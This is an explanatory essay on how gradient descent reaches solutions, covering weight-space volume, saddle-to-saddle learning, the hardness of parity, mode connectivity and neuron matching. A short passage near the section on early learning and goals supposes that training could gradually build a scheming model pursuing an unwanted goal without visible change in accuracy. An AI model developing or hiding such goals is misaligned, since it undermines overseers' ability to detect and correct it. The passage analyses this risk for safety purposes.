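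With 30 examples, the random networks were 17 to 30 percentage points less accurate than the trained networks, and with 600 the gap shrank to between 5 and 14 points. The accuracies of the random networks that fit the data also varied less as the data grew. Pakman and colleagues conclude that SGD's own bias matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. The near match that Mingard and colleagues found with 10,000 images fits this trend.

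The table doesn't show that the gap closes, though. Between 300 and 600 examples, it widened in four of the twelve comparisons. The trend can also look different when we compare error counts. On handwritten digits with 30 examples, the random base network made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many. Compared with SGD, the ratio fell from 1.6 to 1.4. Ordinary networks, whose weights vary continuously, may also behave differently from these binary ones.

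The studies also disagree about the effect of network width. Widening the network usually made the random draw slightly more accurate in the table, made no difference in Peleg and Hein's study, and reduced the random draw's advantage in Yang and colleagues' study. The effect probably depends on the task and on the details of the network.

### Poisoned solutions

Researchers can also measure the volume around a single trained network. Huang and colleagues changed such a network's weights in random directions and recorded how far they could go before the training loss passed a threshold. In a network with n weights, the volume is proportional to the average of the nth power of this distance. A region twice as wide in every direction therefore has 2ⁿ times the volume, so even crude measurements are enough to distinguish two regions.

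They used this method to compare ordinary solutions with "poisoned" ones, which they made by training networks on the usual examples plus extra ones with wrong labels. These networks fit the original training data but do badly on new data. The regions around poisoned solutions were far smaller, which could explain why ordinary training doesn't end up in them. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, repeated the test with handwritten digits and small photographs. Adding as few as 3% wrongly labelled examples usually shrank the region noticeably.

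Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, improved the estimate by searching more often in directions where the weights matter less. They also measured changes in the network's outputs instead of its training loss. In a network with 3.4 million weights, they could distinguish the poisoned solution from the normal one by its smaller volume, even on ordinary training images, where the two behaved the same.

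These results support the volume hypothesis, but the experiments cover only one artificial kind of failure. A poisoned network has to memorize wrong answers on top of the real task, so we would expect it to need more precise weights. Poisoning experiments don't test networks that learn a rule simpler than the right one, such as classifying a digit by the colour beside it. These networks also fail on new data, but their rule may fill more of weight space than the right one.

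### Small regions that generalize well

Fan and colleagues found that good solutions can also occupy small regions. They trained one network on 60 handwritten digits and another on all 60,000, and measured the size of the region around each using only the 60 digits. Both networks fit those digits. The first had the larger region but got only about 67% of new digits right, while the second got about 98%. With 60 examples, the best solutions take up little space, and SGD misses them. Adding data shrinks the large regions of poor solutions faster than the small regions of good ones, until the good regions are the largest left.

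So in this experiment, volume was a better predictor of which networks SGD would find than of which would generalize. The pattern was less regular on two other tasks, a spiral and addition modulo 97, where SGD sometimes settled in a small region even though larger ones fit the same data. Fan and colleagues point out that many small regions can together fill more space than one large region.

Grokking shows why the difference matters. As a network learned modular arithmetic, the region around its weights shrank steadily while its accuracy on new examples rose. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2025) reports that high-volume states generalize better, with an especially large advantage on tasks with grokking. Both findings can be true if each general solution occupies a small region but there are very many such solutions. On this account, gradient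 training first gets stuck in memorized solutions, much as a liquid that cools too fast turns to glass. A random draw weighted by volume would rarely pick those solutions, so it would poorly describe a network that stopped training early.

### How exact could the match be?

Guess and check is only a thought experiment for a language model, even a small one. Scherlis and Belrose estimated a one in 10^360,000,000 chance that random starting weights would behave almost exactly like Pythia 31M, a model with about 31 million weights. They don't know how close this estimate is to the true value, and their method tends to underestimate such chances.

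They think SGD probably doesn't sample exactly from the posterior. Suppose the loss near a solution is (w₁² + 4w₂²)/2, which rises more steeply along w₂. In the posterior, the spread of w₁ is twice that of w₂. Plain gradient descent with tiny steps shrinks w₁ in proportion to e^(−t) and w₂ in proportion to e^(−4t), where t is the training time. If both start with the same spread, the spread of w₁ is about 8,100 times that of w₂ by t = 3. The noise in real SGD doesn't restore the posterior's 2:1 ratio, because it is stronger in steeper directions.

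Scherlis and Belrose find a weaker claim more plausible, that SGD runs end up in separate basins in proportion to each basin's share of the prior. If "basin" means basin of attraction, this is true almost by definition. Mingard and colleagues argue that solutions that fill more of weight space also have larger basins of attraction, but this remains an open question. Scherlis and Belrose suggest estimating the volume of the starting points that lead to a given behaviour, which would allow a direct comparison in networks far too large for guess and check.

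## How does gradient descent build up a solution?

SGD keeps changing the same network, unlike guess and check. In many experiments, the network first learns a crude approximation that removes much of the error and then learns finer distinctions, often with long pauses in between. If training generally builds one solution in stages like this, their order can affect the result.

### Why strong patterns come first

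Even two copies of the toy network f(x) = w₁·w₂·x, side by side, can learn in stages. Each copy has its own input and its own pair of weights. The first should learn to multiply its input by 3, and the second by 1. Researchers call each of these input-output patterns a mode, and 3 and 1 are their strengths.

For a mode of strength s, let p be the product of its two weights and let the loss be (s − p)²/2. If the two weights start out equal and the steps are tiny, p changes at the rate

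dp/dt = 2p(s − p)

where t is the training time. The factor s − p is the remaining error. The factor p is there because the slope for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so small weights change slowly. At first p grows roughly as e^(2st), and then it levels off at s, which gives an S-shaped curve.

Suppose all four weights start at 0.01. The strong mode is half learned at t = 1.7, when the weak one has reached only 0.3% of its target. By t = 2.5 the strong mode is 99% learned, but the weak one doesn't reach 10% until t = 3.5. The total loss therefore drops from 5 to about 0.5, stays there for a while, and then drops to zero.

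*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) derived such curves for linear networks, whose neurons only compute weighted sums. A mode's learning time is roughly inversely proportional to its strength. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026), a network with five modes learned them from strongest to weakest under plain gradient descent. SGD kept these stages despite its batch noise, but took longer.

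The size of the starting weights matters more. If all four weights start at 0.5 instead of 0.01, the weak mode is 43% learned when the strong one is half learned, and the plateau between them disappears.

### From one saddle to the next

During the plateau, the two-mode network is close to a saddle point, where every slope is zero but some directions still lead downhill, as at a mountain pass. Here the strong mode is correct and the weak mode's weights are almost zero.

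Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) showed in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* that many kinds of network have such points. Suppose a network with one neuron has finished training, and we add a second neuron whose weights are all zero. The output stays the same and every slope is still zero, so the small network's solution is also a resting point of the larger network, and usually a saddle. The same holds for the filters of an image network and the attention heads of a transformer. Training that goes from saddle to saddle brings one or a few of these units into use at a time. In this theory, a simple solution is one that needs few units.

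Zhang and colleagues found two reasons why units come into use one after another. In linear networks the order depends on the data, because some modes are stronger than others, while in a simplified attention model it depends on the random initial values, because a unit's growth rate rises more than proportionally with its size. If a unit of size v grows at the rate v², a unit that starts at 0.010 reaches 1 at t = 99, while one that starts at 0.009 has reached only 0.083 by then. The theory therefore predicts that making all modes equally strong should remove the later plateaus in linear networks but only shorten them in the attention model, and simulations confirmed this.

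This analysis of training covers only two-layer networks, and large random starting weights generally prevent the stages. For deep ReLU networks, *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) proves that one component dominates the weights of the deeper layers in the best direction for the first escape from the saddle at zero. In layer ℓ, that component is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as large as any other, which is a factor of 2 for layer 16. Whether deep networks go from saddle to saddle throughout training is still an open problem, according to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025).

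### Simple statistics before complex ones

In experiments, ordinary networks also learn in a particular order, whether or not saddles cause it. An early example, *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019), compared networks that classify images with linear classifiers, which multiply each pixel by a fixed weight and add up the results. One task was to sort photographs from ten classes into two groups of five. Once the network was as accurate as the linear classifier, the linear classifier accounted for 80% of the information that the network's answers gave about the right group. A random classifier of equal accuracy would have accounted for only 31%. The network later became much more accurate but kept what it had in common with the linear classifier, even when trained until it made no errors on the training data.

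In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) looked instead at which features of the data a network uses. They made three imitations of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The crudest contained random images that matched each class only in its average image and in how pairs of pixels vary together. The other two came from image generators and were increasingly realistic. The researchers trained the same network on the real photographs and on each imitation, from the same starting weights, and always tested it on real photographs.

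For about the first 50 steps, the network trained on the crudest imitation was as accurate as the one trained on real photographs, so any information in the photographs beyond averages and pairs made no difference during those steps. Networks trained on the two better imitations kept up for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. The same order appeared in a network that had already been trained on other photographs and so started with large, structured weights, which suggests that small random starting weights are not the only cause.

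Learning more complex statistics doesn't always require a more complex function. Refinetti and colleagues also trained a single neuron, which can only separate two classes with a straight boundary. Training turned that boundary to use the averages first, then the correlations between pairs of inputs, and then more complex statistics.

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, did the reverse by training networks on real photographs and testing them on altered ones. For example, they shifted the pixels of an aeroplane photograph until its simple statistics matched those of another class. After about 1,000 steps, one type of network put over 40% of such photographs in the new class, compared with 10% for random guessing. By the end of training, after about 65,000 steps, this figure was often below 10%.

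They found a similar order in Pythia language models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. They tested the models on nonsense text that matched the training data only in how often each token (a word or part of a word) occurs, or in how often each pair of tokens does. The models' loss on both kinds of text fell to a low point between steps 64 and 256, earlier for single tokens than for pairs. It then rose until about step 1,000 and later fell again, probably because the models had learned to pick up a text's statistics while reading it. Different random seeds gave almost the same curves.

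Nakkiran and colleagues found that networks retain the simple classifier's answers, while Belrose and colleagues found that networks stop relying on simple statistics. Both can be true because simple and complex cues in real photographs usually indicate the same answer, so a network can keep its answers while changing how it reaches them. The experiments show the order in which networks learn, but they don't show that the later mechanism contains the earlier one.

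### Do related programs lie close together?

Some supporters of the program-synthesis view conjecture that later mechanisms often contain earlier ones. They suggest that programs with shared parts lie close together in weight space, and that simple programs lie on downhill paths to more complex ones. Gradient descent could then extend one program into the next without having to enumerate them.

Finding a program one part at a time would take much less work than enumerating whole programs. Suppose a program has five parts, and each part could take any of a thousand forms. There are 10¹⁵ combinations to enumerate. If each correct part reduced the loss by itself, a search that settled one part at a time would need at most 5,000 trials.

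The conjecture also fits the geometry of the loss. With squared error, the loss would fall all the way if a network's outputs could move in a straight line from their current values to the correct ones. But SGD can only change the weights, and there may be no weight change that moves the outputs this way. So how easily training can reach a program depends on which paths the parameter-function map allows.

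Part of the idea that gradient descent builds up a solution in steps has good support. Zhang and colleagues proved that the solutions of small networks lie inside larger networks, and that gradient descent paths connect solutions that each have one more unit than the last. In the experiments on images and text, networks also tended to learn simpler behaviour first.

The step from units to programs is still speculation. A neuron or an attention head does not necessarily correspond to a part of a program. Researchers also have no agreed measure of the distance between two programs, so nobody can yet test whether programs that share parts are close together. Modular addition also fits the conjecture poorly, because the general rule grew alongside the memorized answers and then replaced them.

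### Sudden jumps without lucky guesses

Some abilities appear so suddenly that training seems to have found them by luck. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, using a problem in which a partly correct solution is no better than guessing. The network receives n random bits and must predict whether the number of ones among k secret positions is even or odd. With 50 bits and three secret positions, there are 19,600 possible sets of positions, and knowing only two of the three gives 50% accuracy.

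Many kinds of network learned the task, usually after a long period at 50% accuracy followed by a sudden jump. Random guessing doesn't fit the other results, although it would also produce such a curve. With guessing, the first success is more likely to come on the first try than on any particular later one, yet none of a million training runs succeeded near the start. The time to success depended mainly on the starting weights and very little on which random examples came next. Beyond a certain width, wider networks learned no faster, although guessing would speed up in proportion to the number of neurons.

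Barak and colleagues explain the hidden progress with a version of Fourier analysis that breaks a function of bits into products of bits. If each bit is written as +1 or −1, the right answer is the product of the secret bits. The simplest case is a single ReLU neuron that gives every bit a weight of 1, so it is active when most bits are +1. With a simple loss, the slope for each weight depends on the average product of its bit and the right answer over the inputs that activate the neuron.

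If the bit is secret, it appears twice in this product and cancels out, leaving k − 1 bits. Otherwise the product has k + 1 bits. Whether most bits are +1 is more strongly correlated with the shorter product, so the secret bits have steeper slopes. With five bits, two of them secret, the slopes are −3/16 for the secret bits and +1/16 for the others. The first step of training therefore raises the weights on the two secret bits and lowers the other three, although a single neuron of this kind can't compute the answer.

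In larger problems the difference between the slopes is smaller, and batch noise can hide it at any one step, but the difference accumulates over many steps. Barak and colleagues found that the weights moved steadily away from their starting values while accuracy stayed flat. Their proof for ReLU networks requires special starting weights and very large batches. Their experiments succeeded without either, though mostly on problems with at most 30 bits.

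Gradient descent makes steady progress on this task rather than guessing, but it can be slow. The number of training steps grew roughly as a power of n that increased with k, as does the number of sets that a direct search would have to try. Gradient descent therefore doesn't clearly beat enumeration, and it fails altogether when there are enough secret positions. The network also doesn't pass through a simpler program that partly works, although the adjacency conjecture would suggest that it does.

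These results show that a sudden jump need not be a lucky find, but they don't show what causes the jumps in large language models. Those jumps may occur because each new skill follows its own S-shaped curve, as each mode of a linear network does. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) models the sudden appearance of skills this way.

### What early learning means for goals

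In the two-mode network, each pattern had its own error to correct. When two patterns can correct the same error, the stronger one can remove nearly all of it before the weaker one grows much. Suppose the output is 3p₁ + p₂ and the target is 1, where p₁ and p₂ are again products of two weights that start at 0.01. Either pattern could produce the right output alone, but p₁ grows faster because its coefficient is larger. p₂ stops growing when it supplies about 0.15% of the output, because no error is left.

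Something similar happened with images that paired a handwritten 0 with a car or a handwritten 1 with a truck. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) found that networks relied entirely on the digit, so changing the vehicle had no effect on their answers. But *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) focused on the strongest components of the weights and found that networks do generally pick up information from the vehicles too.

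The same reasoning applies to the agent that trains in mazes where every door is red. If it first learns to approach red things, and this always works, it makes too few errors to learn much about doors. If blue doors appear later in training, the agent makes errors again, but SGD now starts from a network that already approaches red things. The agent might learn to recognize doors in general, or it might just learn to approach blue things too. This is an inference from simpler networks, since none of these experiments measured goals. If it is right, developers should check which behaviours first succeed in training and whether later training includes cases where those behaviours fail.

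Training could build a schemer in stages only if each stage lowered the loss, but the parity experiments show that a very small reduction can be enough. If each step towards an unwanted goal reduced the loss slightly, the goal could develop over thousands of steps without any visible change in accuracy.

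## Which short programs can gradient descent not find?

Gradient descent can find which three of fifty bits determine the answer, but it fails when the secret set of bits is large, even though a short program still computes the answer. This problem is a real example of the combination lock, and it shows how local descent differs from a search over programs.

The task is again parity, which means saying whether the number of ones at certain secret positions of an n-bit input is odd or even, but now the secret positions can be any subset of the n. A program needs n bits to record which positions are secret, plus a few instructions for counting. When n is 30, there are 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, possible subsets, and a typical one contains about 15 positions.

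A small network can compute any of these functions. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) used one hidden layer with ten ReLU neurons per input bit, which is more than enough. They chose the subset at random and trained the network on random inputs. Learning became harder as they added bits, and at around 30 bits no reasonable amount of training raised the network's accuracy above chance.

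### Why the slope barely depends on the target

If each bit is +1 or −1, the parity of a secret subset S is the product of the bits in S, written χ_S(x). Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. For example, x₁x₂ and x₂x₃ agree when their product is +1. That product is x₁x₃, because x₂² is always 1, and x₁x₃ is +1 as often as −1.

Let p(x) be the network's output, and let the loss be half the average squared error. The slope for a single weight is then

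E[p(x)·g(x)] − E[χ_S(x)·g(x)]

where E is the average over all inputs and g(x) is the rate at which the output changes with that weight. The first term is the same for every secret subset, so all the information about S is in the second, which measures how well g correlates with the right parity. Since the parities are uncorrelated with each other, g can't correlate strongly with many of them. In fact its squared correlations with all 2ⁿ parities add up to exactly E[g²]. For a random subset, the expected squared signal is therefore

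E[g²] / 2ⁿ

With n = 30, the squared signal is about a billionth of E[g²], so the signal is about 1/32,768 of the typical size of g. Averaging over m examples reduces the noise to roughly 1/√m of that typical size, so the signal stands out only after about a billion examples. With 100 bits, it would take about 10³⁰. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved a bound of this form for the whole gradient, at any fixed setting of the weights and for any architecture, so a wider or deeper network doesn't help. With only three secret positions, there are far fewer candidates, so the bound doesn't rule out the hidden progress that Barak and colleagues found.

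The difficulty comes from not knowing the subset. If the target is always the parity of all the bits, a suitable recurrent network can learn it, and for any single function, training could start at the solution. But random starting weights don't favour any positions. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, use this symmetry to show that if gradient descent fails on a random subset from all starting weights, it also fails on a typical fixed subset from random starting weights.

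### Forty examples are enough

Parity is easy for a method that treats each example as an equation. Write the bits as 0 and 1 again, and let sᵢ be 1 if position i is in the secret subset and 0 if it isn't. With three positions, suppose the input 110 has an odd count, 011 has an odd count and 111 has an even count. Then, taking remainders after division by 2,

s₁ + s₂ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 1, s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0

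The first and last equations give s₃ = 1, so s₂ = 0 and s₁ = 1. The secret positions are the first and third.

Gaussian elimination solves larger systems in the same way. With 30 bits, 40 random examples determine the subset more than 99.9% of the time, and the calculation takes a few tens of thousands of simple operations. A computer could also quickly test all of the roughly one billion subsets against the 40 examples. With 100 bits, testing every subset is infeasible, but elimination needs only about 110 examples. Levin's search could in principle still succeed, because its candidates include short programs such as Gaussian elimination, but the constant factor might be enormous.

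### What averages can't reveal

Gaussian elimination combines individual examples exactly, while a gradient step averages over them. Learning theorists study the limits of averaging through statistical queries. A statistical-query algorithm can obtain the average of any bounded quantity over the data, with an error of up to a tolerance τ, but it never receives individual examples.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains why such algorithms can't learn parity. If answers are accurate to within τ, each query can test only about 1/τ² parities. With τ = 0.001, that is a million parities per query. There are about 10³⁰ parities on 100 bits, so learning one would take about 10²⁴ queries, however the algorithm chooses them.

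Gradient descent on the full data is close to this model, because each slope is an average. Abbe and Sandon proved that it fails on parity if each update includes a little random noise. At 1,000 bits, their theorem covers about 10³⁰ training steps, with noise variance as small as 10⁻³⁰. The network's size may grow as any fixed power of the number of bits. The theorem holds only for large enough inputs, so the evidence at 30 bits is the experiment and the signal calculation. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) concludes that ReLU networks can represent some targets that full-batch gradient descent can't learn in a reasonable number of steps, though most targets may be easy.

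The argument is weaker for SGD because SGD uses small batches. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) points out that the statistical-query theorems allow worst-case errors. Real batch noise comes from the data, and on some problems SGD does better than these theorems predict.

Barzilai and Shamir proved limits on what unmodified SGD can learn with one example per step. Their targets depend on only a few hidden directions in an input of d numbers. When the signal is weak, the noise moves the first-layer weights almost like a random walk. A random walk has no preferred direction, so the weights' alignment with a hidden direction stays around 1/√d, or 0.01 when d is 10,000. Barzilai and Shamir showed that a two-layer network can't learn certain periodic functions, which extend parity to continuous inputs, unless the number of examples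 grows faster than any fixed power of d. The proof assumes that rare, extreme gradients don't dominate training.

### A network built to learn anything

But Abbe and Sandon also proved that if some efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from a reasonable number of examples, then SGD can learn it about as accurately on a suitable network of reasonable size. The starting weights don't depend on which function in the class is the target, so the network doesn't start with the solution.

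The constructed network is essentially a computer. Some parts carry out the steps of a learning algorithm, such as Gaussian elimination, and SGD leaves them unchanged. Other parts serve as memory, arranged so that a gradient step changes particular weights in a controlled way. SGD changes nothing when the network already gets an example right, so the memory would miss those examples and hold a biased sample. The general construction prevents this by adding random bits to the input.

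This works because SGD can process one example at a time. With large enough batches, averaging mixes the examples, and the negative theorem applies again.

The theorem doesn't describe ordinary networks, which start from random weights. In its construction, the starting weights already contain the learning algorithm, and SGD only operates the memory. Barzilai and Shamir call this construction "highly synthetic". Abbe and Sandon conjecture that SGD fails from random starting weights on functions like parity, even without added noise. Still, their theorem means that "SGD can't learn parity" is false without some condition on the starting weights, the batches or the noise.

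### Which limits depend on unproven assumptions?

These limits on gradient descent follow from how little information particular procedures get from the data. They don't assume that P differs from NP, or that any problem is hard for computers in general, so the refutations of several hardness assumptions in late 2026 don't affect them.

Plain elimination fails on noisy parity with 500 bits, because if 10% of the labels are wrong, the chance that 500 equations are all correct is about 10⁻²³. The Blum–Kalai–Wasserman algorithm looks for small groups of equations that add up to a single unknown, because each extra equation in a group makes the result less reliable. According to *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026), the algorithm's running time on n bits grows as 2 to a power proportional to n/log n, which is only slightly better than exponential.

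The learning parity with noise (LPN) assumption is that no efficient method can learn noisy parity. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) states it precisely: no randomized algorithm whose running time is bounded by a fixed power of n can recover a random secret with constant probability of success. If this is true, no method can learn noisy parity efficiently, including SGD on Abbe and Sandon's special network, so LPN does little to distinguish gradient descent from program search.

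*Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, September 2026) still described LPN as a foundational assumption in cryptography. OpenAI then refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a standard logic problem takes exponential time. That doesn't refute the LPN assumption, which already allows for algorithms somewhat faster than exponential.

Some evidence also comes from learning with errors, a close relative of LPN that uses larger numbers in place of bits and underlies lattice cryptography. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, reports a new quantum attack on some versions with extra algebraic structure, but none on the unstructured ones. No efficient attack on LPN itself was publicly known in early December 2026, but arguments that assume LPN is hard still deserve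 less confidence than the unconditional results.

### When easier parts lead to harder ones

A longer target can be easier to learn than a shorter one. Compare these two functions of bits that are +1 or −1:

x₁x₂x₃

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

In *The merged-staircase property* (2022), Emmanuel Abbe and his co-authors studied functions that depend on a few of many input bits. They asked which of these a two-layer network can learn with SGD when the number of examples grows only in proportion to the number of input bits. When the function is written as a sum of products, a necessary and nearly sufficient condition is that the products can be ordered so that each introduces at most one new bit. The sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ meets this condition. The single product x₁x₂x₃ takes fewer symbols to write but fails because it introduces three bits at once.

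A simplified neuron shows why the order matters. Suppose its output is z + z² + z³, where z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃. When we multiply this out, the coefficient of x₁ includes w₁, the coefficient of x₁x₂ includes 2w₁w₂, and the coefficient of x₁x₂x₃ is 6w₁w₂w₃. The x₁x₂x₃ term's contribution to the gradient for w₃ is therefore proportional to 6w₁w₂, which is 0.0006 if all the weights start at 0.01. But the x₁ term in the target can raise w₁ directly, and the x₁x₂ term can then raise w₂. Once both weights reach 1, 6w₁w₂ is 6, so the contribution is 10,000 times as large.

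This result gives some support to the conjecture that simple programs lie on the way to more complex ones, but limits it to cases where the easier parts help with the target.

### Worked steps in the training data

Training data can supply such parts even when the final answer doesn't. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave networks several small images, each containing a sloping line. The networks had to report whether the number of lines sloping a certain way was odd or even. During training, some networks received only this answer, while others also received the direction of each line. Those given only the answer learned much more slowly, and with enough images per example they made no visible progress, even though they trained for 20,000 steps and the others for only 2,500.

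The same idea works for parity on plain bits. A parity of 15 secret bits takes 14 steps, each multiplying two earlier results. With 30 bits there are 435 possible pairs for the first step, so the squared signal can be around 1/435 of E[g²] instead of a billionth. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) proves that a transformer can learn parity efficiently when it works through intermediate steps. The final function is the same with or without those steps, so program length alone can't explain why they make it easier to learn.

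### Short solutions that training misses

Training might find short programs if it rewarded them directly. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, by Peter Shaw and his co-authors, presents training objectives for transformers that do this. The objectives add the number of bits needed to describe the model to the number needed to describe the right answers given the model. Listing the 12,769 answers for addition modulo 113 takes about 87,000 bits without a model, but almost none given a model that contains the rule.

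They proved that transformers can represent solutions whose total length is close to the best possible. Their construction turns most of the transformer into an interpreter for a universal Turing machine and stores a program in extra symbols placed before the input. The model's description is then about as long as the program. As the transformer gets more layers and memory, the shortest total description comes within a constant of the ideal based on Kolmogorov complexity. The constant can still matter for any real model and data set.

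They also made a version of the objective that gradient descent can optimize, and tested it on an algorithmic task for which they had built a solution by hand. The objective favoured this solution, which was highly compressible and generalized well, but standard optimizers failed to find such a solution from random starting weights. The network could represent a short solution, so the obstacle was reaching one from a random start. The test covers only one task, and better optimizers or starting points might still succeed.

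## Can independently trained networks be merged?

Gradient descent can miss a short program, and the solution it reaches can depend on where it starts. Two networks trained separately on the same data might therefore work in unrelated ways. One way to test this is to average their corresponding weights. Averaging the bits of two unrelated computer programs almost certainly produces junk, even if both programs did the same job, but averaging two networks that work in much the same way might produce a network that still does the job.

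The loss barrier measures how much worse the blends are than the originals. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the weights of two trained networks, let L be the loss, and let α be the second network's share of the blend. The barrier is

B(θ₁, θ₂) = max over α of [ L((1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂) − (1 − α)L(θ₁) − αL(θ₂) ]

where α runs from 0 to 1. The first term is the loss of the blend, and the other two are what we would expect if the loss changed evenly from one network to the other. When the barrier is close to zero, the networks have linear mode connectivity, and researchers say they lie in the same basin. (A basin of attraction is something else, a set of starting points.) Many studies use the error rate in place of the loss.

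### The same neurons in a different order

Two ReLU neurons can compute f(x) = x, because ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) is always x. Both networks below do this, with the same neurons in opposite order. Each cell gives a neuron's input weight and then its output weight.

| Network | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | x |
| B | −1, −1 | 1, 1 | x |
| Average of A and B | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

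The average of A and B outputs zero everywhere. At a fraction α of the way from A to B, the output is (1 − 2α)²x, so it falls to x/4 a quarter of the way along. With squared error on the inputs 1 and −1, the barrier is 1. But if we swap B's two neurons before averaging, B's weights become identical to A's, and the average computes f(x) = x.

Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with the weights into and out of them, changes the list of weights but not the function the network computes. This is called permutation symmetry. A layer of 512 neurons has about 10¹¹⁶⁶ orderings. With the usual random starting weights, every ordering is equally likely, so two runs would almost never end up with the same one, even if they learned the same neurons. Counting possible programs by counting weight settings would therefore count each program an enormous number of times.

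### Curved paths and shared beginnings

The first low-loss paths between trained networks were found without reordering neurons. *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (2018) reports that simple paths of this kind join separately trained image classifiers. Two straight segments are enough, although the loss is high along the direct line. *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (2018) describes another way to find such paths, which treats the path as an elastic band and uses gradient descent to move it to lower loss. These paths show that good solutions are less isolated than they look. But they are weak evidence that the networks at the two ends work alike, because a path optimized for low loss may pass through networks that resemble neither.

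Measuring error along the straight line between two networks' weights is a stricter test. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained two copies of a network from the same starting weights but showed them the data in different random orders. Except in a small network for handwritten digits, the error along this line rose to the level of random guessing.

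Frankle and colleagues then let the copies share the first part of training before they split. Copies of a ResNet-20, a network for small photographs, needed to share only the first 2,000 of 63,000 steps, or 3%, to end up with almost no barrier between them after seeing different data. The shared portion needed was 1.5% for another network on the same photographs, and 16% and 20% for two networks on ImageNet, a much larger collection. Copies that split later also had less time to drift apart, so they repeated the test on the two smaller networks, training the copies for a full-length run after the split. The results were the same.

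We should expect this kind of path dependence from incremental modification, since the early steps determine which region training ends in. But copies that split at the start may still have found the same solution, except that the order of the data affected which neurons perform which functions.

### Matching the neurons

Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) conjectured in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* that, if a network is wide enough, we can remove the barriers between most SGD solutions just by reordering their neurons.

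Without reordering, the barrier was only 0.017 between networks with one hidden layer that read handwritten digits, but it was 0.897, about what random guessing would give, between ResNet-18 networks on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Barriers grew with depth and, beyond a certain point, shrank with width.

Entezari and colleagues could not search all the orderings of the neurons, so they tested the conjecture indirectly. They took one trained network, shuffled its neurons at random, and measured the barriers between the shuffled copies. Across more than 3,000 trained networks, these barriers closely resembled those between independent runs. We would see this if independent runs differed only in the order of their neurons, but we might also see it if they had found different solutions with equally high barriers between them. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa made this objection in *Git Re-Basin*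 (2022) and looked for the orderings directly.

One method of matching two networks' neurons runs both networks on the same data and pairs neurons that respond similarly. A faster method ignores the data and pairs neurons with similar weights. The best order for one layer's neurons depends on the order of the next layer's, so finding the best overall match is intractable. The faster method instead holds every layer but one fixed, finds the best order for that one, and repeats this across the layers until the match stops improving. This takes seconds to minutes.

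After matching, the barrier vanished between three-hidden-layer networks trained to classify handwritten digits. It also vanished between ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10, but only when the networks were many times wider than usual (up to 32 times) and normalized their activity differently. For the larger ResNet-50 on ImageNet, matching removed 67% of the barrier. Matching did not work on networks of ordinary width, early in training, or with some unsuitable learning rates. Ainsworth and colleagues point out that failing to find a good ordering doesn't prove that none exists, which makes the conjecture practically impossible to disprove for any realistically wide network.

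### Why matched networks still fail

Part of the remaining barrier has a simple statistical cause. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022), in *REPAIR*, found that the activities of two matched neurons typically have a correlation of only about 0.4. When we average two equally variable quantities with correlation ρ, the variance of the result is

(0.5 + 0.5ρ) × the original variance

which is 70% of the original when ρ is 0.4. The formula is exact only for the first layer, but the loss of variance builds up with depth. In the last layers of a ResNet-50 the variance had dropped more than tenfold, so those layers responded almost identically to every input.

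Jordan and colleagues corrected this by rescaling and shifting each neuron in the blend, so that the mean and spread of its activity lie between those of the two originals. The corrected network is therefore not strictly a plain average. The barrier between matched ResNet-50s on ImageNet fell from 76 percentage points to 20, and the barrier between ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 fell to 1.5.

With a correlation of 0.4, one neuron's activity accounts for only about 16% of the variation in its partner's, so the runs learn related neurons, not the same neurons in a different order. A LessWrong post about the matching result, *git re basin merging models modulo permutation symmetries*, therefore goes too far for networks like these when it suggests that independent networks might differ in the order of their weights and not in the function they compute.

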